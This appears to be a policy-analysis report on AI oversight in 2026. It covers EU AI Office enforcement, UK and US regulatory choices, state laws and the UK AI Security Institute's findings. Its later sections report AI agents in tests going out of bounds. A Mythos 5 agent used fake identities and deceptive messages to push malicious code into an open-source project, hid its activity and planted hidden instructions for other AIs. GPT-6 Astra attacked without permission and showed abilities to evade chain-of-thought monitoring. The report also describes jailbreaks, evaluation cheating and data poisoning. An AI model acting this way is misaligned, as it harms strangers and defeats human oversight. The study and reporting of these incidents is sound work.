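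The Commission could instead have made the Code generally valid through an implementing act, a legal instrument that needs no company's signature. Nemitz and Oueslati thought the Commission was using less leverage than it had, and they seem right on this point. A regulator that can impose a text doesn't need to soften it to get signatures, although imposing the Code on American companies in mid-2025 would have meant a fight with Washington.

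### Enforcement since August 2026

The AI Office's powers began on 2 August 2026. By 6 December it had announced no fines or formal investigations under the Act, but it had sent several rounds of questions, and its tone had become sharper.

Enforcement began gently. The AI Office said it preferred to start with "technical compliance dialogues" and hold its formal powers in reserve, according to Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026). Mätzler, a lawyer who represents model providers, found the office's supervision before August "very cooperative". Asharq Al-Awsat's *EU Says Necessary to Monitor High Risk AI Systems* (2026) reported that on 31 July, after OpenAI and Anthropic had both disclosed that their models had broken into outside systems, senior Commission officials said developers should have tools to monitor their systems for security risks.

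The office sent its first formal requests in late August. It required some developers of the most advanced models to explain how they protect a model from theft, how much access they give outside evaluators and how they monitor use after release. It also sent more than 30 companies questions about copyright. Virkkunen told Euractiv that the office had contacted companies that had not published the required summary of their training data or had ignored informal questions (*L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*).

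She would not name the recipients, but said some providers did not get the security questions because the office already had a close dialogue with them. This is efficient, but it would worry a critic of regulatory capture. A company on good terms with the office answers in private conversation, while one that keeps its distance gets a formal letter and risks a fine if it doesn't reply or gives a misleading answer.

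In September the Commission publicly raised a model recall in connection with specific incidents for the first time, according to Cornelißen's *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (2026). OpenAI confirmed on the 5th that its agents had used a wiki in Graz, Austria, as a message board, and two days later the Commission confirmed that the company had filed an incident report. On the 11th Regnier told reporters that it was high time for "these providers to get their house in order" and that the Commission could restrict, withdraw or even recall models in extreme cases.

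Regnier's remark comes close to an adverse finding against a named company, since he was answering a question about OpenAI's agents. But it was a rebuke at a press briefing, not backed by test results. He also declined to say when the Commission received OpenAI's report. OpenAI's leadership reportedly knew about the wiki weeks before confirming it publicly, and without the date of the report, outsiders cannot check whether the company reported without undue delay.

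Around the same time, the EU's cybersecurity agency (ENISA), which is separate from the AI Office, got access to Anthropic's Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and began testing them.

In October the AI Office sent requests to OpenAI and Anthropic. It had judged the documents they disclosed voluntarily to be insufficient, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which summarises a Euronews report. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) says the Commission wanted to know how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU and what the companies had since changed. The Commission also asked about reports that new frontier models are becoming harder to monitor.

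On 4 December Bloomberg reported that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic, which could open that month or in January. A spokesperson replied that the Commission had only sent requests and was assessing the answers, according to *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026).

A case may fail on legal grounds. Some lawyers doubt that the Act applies, because it exempts research and both companies' models escaped during testing. But people familiar with the Commission's thinking told Bloomberg that the incidents could still count as a failure to assess risks during internal research. If the lawyers are right, a company could face strict duties once a model is on sale but hardly any a week earlier, when the model may be just as capable of breaking into someone's network.

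Staffing is the other limit. A Commission official told Soares that the AI Office has 145 people, of whom 34 work on regulation and compliance and 38 on AI safety. The Commission has asked for 38 more staff in the 2027 budget. In an open letter summarised by Uuk, three think tanks pointed out that the most demanding duties depend on what companies declare about themselves, and urged the EU to build the capacity to check those declarations.

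The EU's simplification package, the AI Omnibus, left these powers largely alone and gave frontier developers no extra time. It postponed the rules for high-risk AI systems, such as those used in hiring, to December 2027, and the rules for systems built into regulated products to August 2028. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* notes that the delay does not directly affect the office's powers over general-purpose models. The package also bans, from 2 December 2026, systems that generate child sexual abuse material or non-consensual sexually explicit content.

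The Commission has been willing to act against technology companies under other laws. In January 2026 it opened an investigation into X under the Digital Services Act over sexualised images made with xAI's chatbot, Grok (Help Net Security, *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope*, 2026). It also announced an €890 million fine for Google under the Digital Markets Act. Trump then accused the EU of "robbing" American companies and threatened "a very big price". Officials will have that threat in mind when they decide whether to open a case against OpenAI or Anthropic.

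### Influence without recruits

The people who wrote the Code were mainly academics, but industry still got much of what it wanted on copyright and, for a while, on discrimination. To the extent that companies weakened the text, they did it through workshops, lobby papers, the threat not to sign and a friendly US government. None of this required a former lab employee inside the AI Office, so judging the risk of capture by counting such employees would have missed it.

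The closest thing to a staffing problem involved contractors. The Commission hired the consultancies Wavestone and Intellera and the think tank CEPS to support the AI Office during the drafting of the Code. Wavestone won a Microsoft partner award during that work, at the end of 2024. Intellera belongs to Accenture, which calls itself a key partner of Amazon, Google and Microsoft, and all the big technology companies were paying members of CEPS. Sources told Corporate Europe Observatory that the three contractors prepared meetings and reviewed or summarised written comments. Whoever summarises hundreds of comments can affect which ones the chairs take seriously, though the group's investigation contains no example of a slanted summary. Christoph Demmke, a professor of public management, told the investigators that such ties are not automatically a conflict of interest but could be politically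 problematic.

The Code is not evidence that hiring from industry is harmless, because there is no second Code, written by former OpenAI and DeepMind staff under the same pressure, to compare it with. Such a team might have conceded more out of sympathy, or less because it could tell when a company was exaggerating the difficulty of a measure. The provider workshops existed partly because the drafters needed to learn things the companies knew about their models. An office with more of that knowledge in-house could have relied on the companies less.

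The experts' own concerns may have mattered more than any tie to industry. Yoshua Bengio, who chaired the group on technical measures, is one of the best-known scientists to warn of catastrophic risks from AI, and the provisions on those risks stayed largely intact through drafting. Hugging Face objected to the third draft's emphasis on such risks. But the large developers were already testing for some of them, so they had less reason to fight those provisions than a copyright rule that threatened their supply of training data.

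## Why Britain and the US federal government wrote few binding rules

The experts who wrote the Code of Practice were adding detail to an existing law. Britain and the US federal government have no such law, so on stringency alone both look far more lenient than the EU. Prime ministers, presidents and legislators, not the testers, chose to go without one, and some of their reasons are on record.

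### The British bill

In 2023 Rishi Sunak's government left AI to existing regulators, and Sunak said that Britain would not "rush to regulate". Ministers wrote in the UK institute's founding paper that the institute was not a regulator and would not determine regulation. In *The urgent need for UK AI legislation now*, a one-page case for a bill, the Conservative peer Holmes (2026) writes that every government since 2016 has concluded that Britain needed no general AI law.

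Labour, by contrast, promised binding rules in its 2024 manifesto for the few companies that build the most powerful models. After it won, the King's Speech of July 2024 repeated the aim in vaguer words, but no bill followed. The Guardian reported in February 2025 that ministers had held the bill back to stay in step with the new Trump administration. In June it reported that Kyle now wanted a broader bill that also covered copyright, and that this would take at least another year. A planned consultation was also delayed, according to evidence given to Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights. The government had described the bill's scope as "tomorrow's models, not today's", so the committee could expect the bill to do little about systems like ChatGPT.

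If The Guardian was right, relations with Washington delayed the bill more than any technical advice did.

The incidents of summer 2026, in which AI agents broke into outside systems during tests, revived calls for a law. In August the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, defended voluntary testing without ruling out legislation (eWeek, *UK Weighs Statutory AI Pre-Deployment Testing Amid Agent Security Incidents*). Chi Onwurah asked Narayan whether voluntary commitments were still enough in the same House of Commons letter that questioned Matt Clifford's job at Anthropic. A few days later the government declined to support Labour MP Alex Sobel's bill to ban superintelligent AI, but it was "exploring" narrower measures (Figueiredo, 2026, *UK govt won't back ban on superintelligent AI*).

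On 14 September the rights committee, which Sobel chairs, asked for a much wider law than the one Labour had promised. Its main concerns in *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026) were discrimination, privacy and redress for people harmed by AI systems. The committee objected that developers can pass liability on to the businesses that use their models, even though those businesses are often less able to prevent the harm. Sobel wanted a single AI regulator with "the teeth to ensure enforcement", according to the committee's press notice, *Wide-ranging AI Bill needed to address severe human rights risks* (2026).

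Narayan's answers varied. He wrote to Liam Byrne, the business committee's chair, that the government was keeping "the full range of potential interventions under consideration" (Narayan, 2026). But at the Labour conference he argued that Britain had in effect already banned superintelligence, because copyright law made it illegal to train a frontier language model there. He therefore saw no need to "do a bill for the sake of doing a bill" (Breese, 2026, *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety*). John Buyers, a technology lawyer, replied that the minister was overstating the law. A developer that trains on unlicensed material risks a lawsuit from the owners, which is different from a ban. Copyright law also does not stop a company from selling Britons a dangerous model that it trained in California.

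In its formal reply to the rights committee on 20 November, the government again pointed to the existing specialist regulators. Ten days later the new prime minister, Andy Burnham, told senior MPs that the world was approaching "a dangerous tipping point", at which AI might improve itself without human direction. He proposed a "Manchester Compact" with four principles. Humans should be able to tell when AI is going wrong and step in, developers should be open about risks and report incidents quickly, independent experts should check how developers manage those risks, and AI should serve good ends. *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026) also mentions another £500 million for testing, cyber defence and the protection of public services, but no new powers for the UK institute.

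Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026) reports that Burnham, when asked about an AI bill, indicated that common international principles should come first, and that the government has set no timetable for a bill. He hopes to agree the compact at the G20 summit in November 2027, but accepted that some safeguards might have to start sooner. A law passed after the summit would come more than three years after the manifesto promise.

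There is a decent argument for this order. Britain hosts about 4% of the world's AI computing capacity but has sovereign control over only about 0.1%, according to the Oxford Martin School's *Oxford researchers warn Parliament that the UK cannot rely on access* (2026). Almost all of the most advanced models come from abroad, so a developer that disliked a British law might keep its best model out of Britain. The EU took that risk, but it has a much bigger market.

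The argument would be more convincing if Britain had joined existing international efforts. As of September, it had not signed a Finland-led declaration calling for human control of AI and mandatory measures before release, according to Wingate's *Burnham urged to back international call for tougher AI rules* (2026).

### A tester without a regulator

In July 2026 the Ada Lovelace Institute, an independent research body, reported that the UK institute had built world-class technical capacity but still depended on companies' cooperation and was "disconnected from regulatory action", according to MLex's *UK AI model testing leaves regulatory enforcement gap* (2026). This means that no British official is responsible for acting when the testers find a dangerous capability.

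The Ada Lovelace researchers wanted a regulator, separate from the UK institute, that could compel access to models, set conditions for release and intervene when someone identified a harm. Under their plan, a former lab scientist could go on testing models, while an official who did not need to stay on good terms with the company would decide what to do about the results.

Hiring lab scientists may also have affected the politics of a bill. In an article for the think tank CEPA, Granados Hernández argues that recruiting from DeepMind and other labs helped the UK institute win companies' trust, and with it access to their models. She holds a Google-sponsored fellowship there, so she is not a neutral judge of the arrangement. If she is right, industry recruits made voluntary testing work better.

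Some people use that success to argue that Britain doesn't need to regulate the models themselves, because the UK institute already provides the protection. Ritchie, in *Burnham should regulate AI at the model level*, answers that the institute can only advise. He is right, but a minister who wants to avoid a fight with American companies can still point to a respected team of testers, and this becomes easier as the team gets better. So recruits from the labs could have weakened the case for a bill even if none of them opposed it.

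In November, the UK institute warned Burnham in a letter that AI capabilities could "advance faster than the ability to oversee and control them", while stressing how uncertain this was. He read the letter out to the MPs, and *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham* (Byrne, 2026) gives the transcript. The passages he quoted describe the danger but do not propose a remedy.

Burnham also said that he had intervened partly because of conversations with the labs, some of which had told him that "intervention is needed". Two days earlier he had spoken to the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind. As in Brussels, the companies could reach decision-makers directly.

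### What Washington repealed

The US federal government once imposed some binding duties on frontier developers. In October 2023 President Biden signed an executive order that used the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law, to make companies report the training of their largest models and share the results of their safety tests. Trump campaigned against the order and revoked it on his first day back in office, in January 2025. The Center for American Progress, a think tank, argues in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* that the order's two main kinds of regulation, for AI and cloud companies, were small compared with what Trump's officials did in 2026.

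The administration also renamed the US center that June and made it responsible for defending American companies against foreign rules. Testers who disagreed could resign but had no power to keep the old mandate.

The administration then tried to stop the states from regulating AI in the absence of federal rules. After the Senate voted 99 to 1 in July 2025 to remove a ten-year freeze on state AI laws from a budget bill, Trump signed an order in December that told the Justice Department to challenge such laws in court. The department later joined a lawsuit by xAI against Colorado's law on algorithmic discrimination, according to the law firm Pillsbury. In June 2026 a bipartisan draft in Congress proposed a federal framework that would temporarily suspend some state AI laws.

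By then Anthropic's Mythos model, which is unusually good at hacking, had changed the discussion. Some officials talked publicly of an "FDA for AI", a reference to the agency that approves medicines, according to Tech Policy Press' *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order*. The order they drafted in May was much weaker. It already ruled out compulsory licensing and offered the government up to 90 days with a model before the developer shared it with other partners. Some industry officials wanted 14 days, according to the lobbying firm BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026).

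Trump cancelled the signing on 21 May. *Trump Administration Issues Revised AI Executive Order After Abandoned Signing* (binarybreakaway, 2026) quotes him as saying he did not want anything to get in the way of America's lead. The version he signed on 2 June allowed up to 30 days, much nearer to what those industry officials wanted than to the May draft. It's hard to say how much this matters, since a developer may decline to take part.

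The signed order, the White House's *Promoting Advanced AI Innovation and Security* (2026), also shows how little say the US center had. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models count as "covered frontier models", using a classified test of each model's hacking ability. The Treasury and the security agencies design the voluntary framework and consult, among others, the commerce secretary, who acts through the head of NIST. The order does not name the center.

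### Two releases in 2026

The US government did restrict at least one frontier release in 2026, through the June export controls on Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) confirms that the controls began three days after the models' release and lasted until 30 June. The government did not impose them under the executive order.

The Commerce Department cited two other grounds in its letter, according to Mayer Brown. One is a section of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 that allows temporary controls on new technologies essential to national security. The other is a regulation that lets officials require a licence when goods might reach military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia.

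The letter stretched both rules. It treated using a model over the internet as an export, although the department had advised companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that using software remotely was generally not an export. It also covered every foreign person in the world, while the second rule concerns particular countries. A customer with employees in Canada sued to have the directive set aside.

The other case involved OpenAI, which on 26 June released GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners, saying the government had requested this. Sam Altman, its chief executive, called this "bad news". On 8 July Axios reported that the administration had approved a broad launch. OpenAI cited no legal order, and there may not have been one, but the company had seen two weeks earlier what could happen to a competitor.

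The Center for American Progress calls the result a "de facto" licensing system. The think tank opposes the administration, but here it relies mostly on the companies' own statements, and its description seems about right for the summer of 2026. But a normal licensing system has published criteria. The administration reportedly finished its voluntary framework in August and kept it secret, so a company can't tell in advance what would get its model held back.

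These restrictions are odd evidence of strictness. Anthropic was already in a legal fight with the Department of War, which had declared the company a supply chain risk in February, and Just Security noted speculation that the government was singling it out. The immediate cause was a report by Amazon researchers, who had got Fable to find software vulnerabilities despite its safeguards. Anthropic answered that every model it tried, including its small Haiku 4.5, could write the same attack code. It also says that researchers at the US center tested the safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong. If Anthropic describes their view accurately, the toughest federal action of the year went further than the government's own testers would have gone.

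Amazon is a large investor in Anthropic and also sells its own models. Mayer Brown, citing public reports, writes that a US company took the concerns to senior officials. That company's warning led the government to take another company's product off the market. The case does not fit well with the usual picture of industry influence, in which companies press for weaker oversight.

Anthropic got its models back after training a new filter to block the technique described in the Amazon report. It also promised the government earlier access to future models, computing power for testing, and staff to work alongside the testers.

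### The states

Several states passed binding laws while the federal government relied on voluntary agreements. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large frontier developers to publish a safety framework, protect whistleblowers and report critical safety incidents within 15 days. The state can seek up to $1 million in penalties for each violation.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and covers developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. They must also publish frameworks, but they have only 72 hours to report an incident, and a first violation carries a fine of up to $1 million, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). Illinois's SB 315 takes effect at the same time. From 2028 it will also require large developers to have an independent audit every year, the first such requirement in any state, according to the law firm Morrison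 Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026).

The fines are small compared with Europe's. For a company with $10 billion in turnover, the AI Act's 3% fine comes to $300 million, or 300 times California's maximum for one violation. None of the three laws requires a developer to get a state's permission before releasing a model. A developer that hides an incident does break the law in California, but not in Britain.

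Industry did much to shape these laws, mostly from outside government. In 2024 California's legislature passed SB 1047, which would have required safety testing and a way to shut a model down. OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed the bill, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. He then asked a group of scholars for advice, and their report influenced SB 53, a lighter law that relies mainly on disclosure. Anthropic endorsed SB 53 and later hired one of the group's three leaders, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, as its chief global affairs officer.

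New York legislators had passed fines of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. The governor negotiated these down to $1 million and $3 million. Meanwhile, Leading the Future, a campaign fund backed by the investors Andreessen Horowitz and by OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, spent money against the Act's sponsor, Alex Bores, when he ran for Congress.

Companies disagreed about federal policy too. The day before the export controls, The American Bazaar reported that Anthropic was urging Washington not to block state AI laws until federal standards existed. People with an industry background may therefore want opposite things. Someone from Anthropic's policy team and a partner at Andreessen Horowitz would probably give a president very different advice about SB 53.

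### Staff, ministers and advisers

Lab alumni at the testing bodies can fairly say that nobody gave them the power to write rules. Sunak had decided against a law before Irving arrived at the UK institute in April 2024. Christiano joined the US center that same month and had no say over whether the next president kept Biden's order. Burns was in office for four days. US states wrote their laws without any comparable testing body, which also supports this defence. Binding rules have depended on what legislators would pass and what a governor, president or prime minister wanted.

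Critics can reply that industry had its influence through other offices, and in the US they have a strong case. The December 2025 order directed David Sacks, a technology investor, and Michael Kratsios to draft a federal law that would override conflicting state AI laws. But Trump didn't need much persuading. He had promised to repeal Biden's order before he appointed Sacks, and many Republicans with no financial stake in AI think that regulation would give China the lead.

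The case is weaker in Britain. Clifford, a technology investor, wrote the government's AI Opportunities Action Plan of January 2025. The plan was criticised in the evidence to the rights committee for having large ambitions for AI adoption but proposing little action on risks. The plan may have encouraged ministers to put growth first, but they also had Trump's tariffs and a weak economy to consider, and nothing published shows that Clifford argued against the frontier bill.

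Jade Leung's role is harder to judge, because for a year she both helped run the testing and advised the prime minister. The bill was already late when she became his adviser. Her advice on it is not public, so she might have pressed for the bill without success.

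## What the UK institute said in public about developers

Leung's advice to the prime minister is private, but the institute she helped to run (AISI) published 97 blog posts between February 2024 and late October 2026. Most deal with testing methods, software tools, grants or agreements with other governments. The few about a particular company are the best public record of how willing the institute is to embarrass a developer.

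### Counting the blog entries

The counts below are based on each entry's title and one-line summary. An entry goes in the "named" column if either names an AI developer or one of its models, for any reason. It also goes in the "tested" column if the institute examined that model. A fault means the named model did something harmful nobody had asked it to do, or its safeguards failed. A high hacking score doesn't count as a fault, because a model can be very good at hacking and still refuse to help a criminal.

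| Year | Entries | Developer or model named | Named model tested | Fault reported in a named model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 23 | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| 2025 | 33 | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| 2026, to late October | 41 | 9 | 7 | 3 |
| Total | 97 | 16 | 10 | 3 |

The count includes the August 2026 incident report as an exception to the rule. Its summary mentions only "AI agents", but its text identifies the models, and the count would be useless without the institute's most serious adverse finding. The other two faults come from a September report on OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and an October follow-up to the August report. The three reports cover only two episodes and appeared within twelve weeks.

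Some entries were hard to place. In April 2026 the institute described how OpenClaw, an open-source agent, worked out the institute's name and a human operator's identity from inside a closed test environment. This entry is not in the named columns because OpenClaw is software that runs on top of a model, and the leak was the institute's own. An October 2025 entry on data poisoning (planting harmful examples in the text a model learns from) names Anthropic, but as a research partner, and the weakness it describes affects models in general.

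A November 2025 entry covers alignment tests on three Claude models. These tests look for signs that a model acts against its users' or developers' intentions. The summary gives no result, so the entry counts as a test without a fault. The spring 2026 report on OpenAI's GPT-5.5 is mainly about hacking skill, but Digital Today reported that the institute also got past the model's safeguards in about six hours. Under a looser counting rule, that would be a fourth fault. Other full reports may also contain faults that their summaries leave out, so the true counts for 2024 and 2025 may be higher than zero.

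Eight of the ten entries on tests of named models concern Anthropic, OpenAI or both, and the other two concern Chinese models. Google DeepMind appears only as the former employer of some recruits and as a research partner. Meta and xAI do not appear.

The companies with named faults are therefore ones where the institute's leaders used to work or had invested. Favouritism would produce the opposite pattern, but differences in access are probably a simpler explanation. The institute can only find faults in models it gets to test, so a developer that refuses access will never appear in the last column. This makes the count a somewhat misleading measure, because the most cooperative companies get the most bad publicity.

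No title or summary in almost three years mentions a test of a DeepMind model. This absence is harder to explain, because Irving came from DeepMind and the company has a research agreement with the institute. Its models may well be among those the institute tested but did not name.

### From anonymous models to named ones

The institute published its first technical results in May 2024. It had tested several publicly available models that April and found that even "basic" jailbreaks got past their safeguards. A jailbreak is a prompt that gets a model to answer a request its developer trained it to refuse. Hogarth summarised the results in AISI's *Fourth progress report*. He didn't name any of the models, and since all of them had weak safeguards, the finding didn't embarrass any one company very much. He also mentioned that the institute had tested one frontier model before release, but didn't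 name that model either.

In April 2024 the British and American governments agreed to test models jointly, share access and exchange staff. Under this agreement, their safety institutes tested an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and then OpenAI's o1 before release. They published a report on each, on 19 November and 18 December. Developers had not previously let two governments examine an unreleased product and write about it by name.

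Joint reports did not become routine, and the next one on a named model appeared in July 2026. It covered Kimi K3, a Chinese model, which the testers found less capable at hacking than the leading closed American models.

In 2025 the institute mostly went back to reporting test results anonymously. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published that December, pools two years of tests on more than 30 systems. The institute wrote that it did not intend to "benchmark or compare specific models or developers". By then it had named only five of the models it had tested in the titles and summaries on its blog.

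The pooled findings reflected badly on the industry as a whole. In every system they tried, testers found universal jailbreaks, meaning attacks that work across many kinds of harmful request. The effort needed varied greatly between systems. Experts took ten minutes to get past one model's safeguards against requests about biological weapons and similar misuse, and more than seven hours to get past those of another model released six months later. Basic jailbreaks that anyone could find still worked on some recent systems.

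The institute knew which companies protected their models badly and did not tell the public. It had a decent reason, since naming a weak model would help attackers choose a target. It also needed those companies to keep granting access. But a hospital or a bank choosing a model would have found the names very useful, and the institute could have published a ranking without the attack methods.

Reports on what new models could do began naming the models again in the spring of 2026. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* gives the pass rates on the institute's expert-level hacking tasks: 71.4% for GPT-5.5, 68.6% for Anthropic's Mythos Preview, 52.4% for GPT-5.4 and 48.6% for Anthropic's Opus 4.7. GPT-5.5 also completed a 32-step attack on a simulated corporate network in two of ten attempts. No model completed a second simulated attack, on an industrial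 control system.

These are named findings about dangerous abilities, but they aren't really criticism, since a company that sells its model to security teams might advertise such numbers. The same applies to the most recent test, published after the period the table covers. In *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra*, AISI's Cyber and Autonomous Systems team (2026) tested three OpenAI models on a simulated company network with no deliberately planted way in. GPT-6.2 Astra broke in on all 12 attempts, the fastest in 5 hours and 18 minutes at an estimated cost of $50, according to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026). The testers had switched off its cyber safeguards, no security team was defending the network, and a mistake in the setup gave the model a head start.

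### The incident of July 2026

The institute's most serious finding began as an accident in its own test environment. On 25 July 2026 its staff started a routine exercise to compare two simulated networks. They told AI agents to break in and retrieve a protected piece of data, and ran the exercise 122 times with seven models. They left the internet connection on so the agents could download tools, and switched off the developers' cyber classifiers, the filters that block dangerous hacking activity.

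On the morning of 28 July the security team noticed unusual data leaving the test systems. Staff found that an agent had been attacking real people, and they stopped the runs within about an hour. AISI's *Incident Report*, published on 4 August, gives the number of actions and runs for each of the two models involved. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) adds the number of Mythos 5 runs affected.

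| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Unsanctioned actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 (Anthropic) | 43 | 9 | 17 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | 35 | 1 | 2 |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 122 | 10 | 19 |

Mythos 5 went out of bounds in about a fifth of its runs, and GPT-5.6 Sol in about 3%. Most of the 19 actions came from one long campaign by a single Mythos 5 agent, which tried to slip malicious code into a public open-source project. This is a supply-chain attack, which corrupts software that other people rely on.

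The agent researched the project's maintainers, invented several identities and used them to press one of the maintainers to accept the code. When someone challenged the code in public, the agent edited its earlier activity to look harmless. It also sent deceptive messages to real people and tried to plant hidden instructions for other AI systems. The maintainer refused the code. The institute found no real-world harm as a result, but said the margin between failure and success had been narrow in several cases.

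The agent left public messages offering to work with other agents on the same task, and some later agents found and used what it had left behind. One of Sol's two actions seems to be an example, since OpenAI (2026) wrote that Sol had reused an access token that another lab's agent had left in public. In its other action, Sol made a server holding attack code reachable from the internet, though the setup did not work. This data does show a gap between the two models, but Sol's share resulted partly from the other agent's behaviour.

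Four separate incidents that Anthropic disclosed that summer had a different cause. According to Anthropic, an outside testing partner had told Claude that it had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected it anyway. At the UK institute, by contrast, the testers had chosen to leave the connection on.

### What the institute got wrong

AISI blamed itself for much of this. Its staff had accepted the risk of open internet access with earlier models and "did not revisit that judgment quickly enough" as models improved. Nobody was watching the runs live, and the alert came from general security monitoring. No one had told the agents how they could use the internet or that deceiving people was off limits. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions made the task appear impossible within the intended scope. The institute added that this mistake does not fully explain the behaviour,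 because some agents did the same when they had everything they needed.

This account is unusually frank for a government body, but it slightly understates the institute's responsibility. On 21 July, four days before the exercise began, the institute had published an entry reporting that models cheated in all of its cyber capability evaluations. In April it had described the OpenClaw leak. Its own researchers had therefore given it good reason to expect that a capable model would look for a way around a hard task. The institute also described the episode as behaviour it exists to uncover in "a controlled evaluation", but the exercise was not very controlled, because it let an agent bother strangers for up to three days.

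The institute would have found it difficult to keep the affair secret, because GitHub, which hosts the project, and several of the people the agent contacted had to learn what had happened. But it could still have withheld the names of the models, as it had in many earlier reports. Instead it published them a week after discovering the incident. It told OpenAI only on 3 August, a day before publication, which left the company little time to argue about the wording. If the institute had put its relations with OpenAI first, it would probably have told the company sooner and published later.

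At first, the companies focused on how the institute had run the test. OpenAI stressed that the testers had lowered the safeguards and had not told the agents how to use the internet. Anthropic said the incident showed "the need for a broader conversation" about testing capable agents safely, according to Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing*. Both points are fair, but they omit that five other models did nothing comparable under the same conditions.

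### The October follow-up

In October the institute returned to why Mythos 5 had behaved this way. It wrote that better containment was essential, but that it also wanted to understand the failure of alignment (whether a model reliably acts as its developers and users intend) (AISI, 2026).

In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) rebuilt the exercise as a simulation and reran it. Mythos 5 often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that the people it was attacking were part of the test. It also frequently attacked in situations where, when the researchers asked it directly, it answered that attacking would harm real people. Results were similar for other companies' models, though the problem was especially pronounced in Mythos 5.

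This weakens the most convenient excuse for the model, that it honestly thought the whole thing was a game. A person who knows a gun is loaded when asked, but decides it must be a toy whenever he wants to fire it, is not making an ordinary mistake. The comparison may be unfair to a language model, because its written reasoning may not show what drives its actions. Either way, whoever monitors the model will read a plausible justification just before the model does something harmful.

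Anthropic published its own assessment on the same day. Both organisations found Mythos 5 the most aggressive model they tested but disagreed about why newer models behaved better, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026). One explanation is improved training. The other is that newer models are more likely to detect that they are being tested, in which case the improvement might disappear in ordinary use. The institute disagreed publicly with a developer about whether its fix worked, so it was not simply repeating the company's account.

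### GPT-6 Astra

The report on GPT-6 Astra is probably better evidence of the institute's independence than the incident is, because this time nothing forced the institute to publish.

OpenAI released Astra on 3 September 2026. Its *Safety overview* (2026) called the model "better aligned than GPT‑5.6 Sol" and better at staying within its authorised scope. The institute had tested Astra before release, and on 28 September it published *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026). In these simulations, Astra carried out unsanctioned attacks at a higher rate than both Sol and the older GPT-5.5.

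The test imitated the July exercise. The institute gave Astra a hard hacking challenge in which earlier attempts had failed and internet access seemed to be on by accident. Other AI models simulated the internet, so nothing Astra did reached a real system. The testers again switched off the cyber classifiers.

The detailed figures first appeared in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety document that accompanied the release. When the instructions did not mention whether the internet was in bounds, Astra attacked in 60 of 499 simulations (12%). When they explicitly ruled it out, Astra attacked in 2 of 500. In 81% of a set of runs, Astra tried to ask the user for permission, but in 27% it went ahead after receiving only automated replies. Sometimes its written reasoning showed that it had recognised the replies as automated.

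Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6 Astra ran supply-chain attacks in 29.2% of UK AISI simulations*, gives a much higher rate than the 12% in OpenAI's document. The two figures most likely come from different sets of simulations or different ways of counting, so they do not show that the model got worse during September.

OpenAI and the institute can both be right about Astra because they tested it in different situations. OpenAI reran more than 54,000 tasks based on its employees' coding work, most of them ordinary office work, and found 34 serious warnings for Astra, against 73 for Sol. The institute chose a situation likely to encourage cheating. OpenAI's figures offer some reassurance to a company that uses Astra to fix software bugs, but the institute's are a concern for anyone who gives it a very hard hacking task without forbidding internet access.

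Even so, the two presentations differ greatly. OpenAI included the institute's attack figures in its document, but the passage on those tests has no comparison with Sol. Anyone who read only the launch material would have thought Astra was the safer model on this kind of behaviour. The institute corrected that impression in its own name 25 days after the release. It may have finished the comparison only after the release, but customers would have found it more useful on the first day.

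What the simulations prove is also in some doubt. Astra often considered that the environment might be fake, and it sometimes correctly spotted flaws in the simulation. In the September system card, the institute said that attacks would be notably weaker evidence about the real world if Astra made them only when it correctly recognized that no real people were involved. By October, Järviniemi and colleagues recommended that testers treat such attacks as important evidence anyway. The work on Mythos 5 supports that recommendation, since that model had mistaken real people for simulated ones.

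The institute also examined how easily someone could monitor Astra by reading its chain of thought, the reasoning that a model writes out before it answers. Without writing out any reasoning, Astra could solve maths problems that take a person about 31 minutes, compared with under four minutes for Sol. It followed instructions about what to put in its reasoning 93% of the time, compared with 48% for Sol. The institute concluded that Astra had abilities that could help it evade monitoring. But it had not tested whether Astra does so, and the maths result might be inflated if the model had seen similar problems in training.

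The institute found no case in which Astra sabotaged AI safety research without being told to, and it reported this good result alongside the bad ones.

### Models and company decisions

All three named adverse findings concern the behaviour of a model. In the 97 titles and summaries, the institute never criticises a decision by a named developer, such as releasing a model too early or spending too little on safeguards, and never advises against a release.

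The UK institute had limited time with OpenAI's Astra and did not complete its tests of how the model evades monitoring while working as an agent, which is how many customers would use it. The institute recorded this limitation in OpenAI's system card and made no claim about how well people could monitor the model overall. A blunter tester might have written that OpenAI should not release Astra until the tests were complete, but the institute left that judgment to readers.

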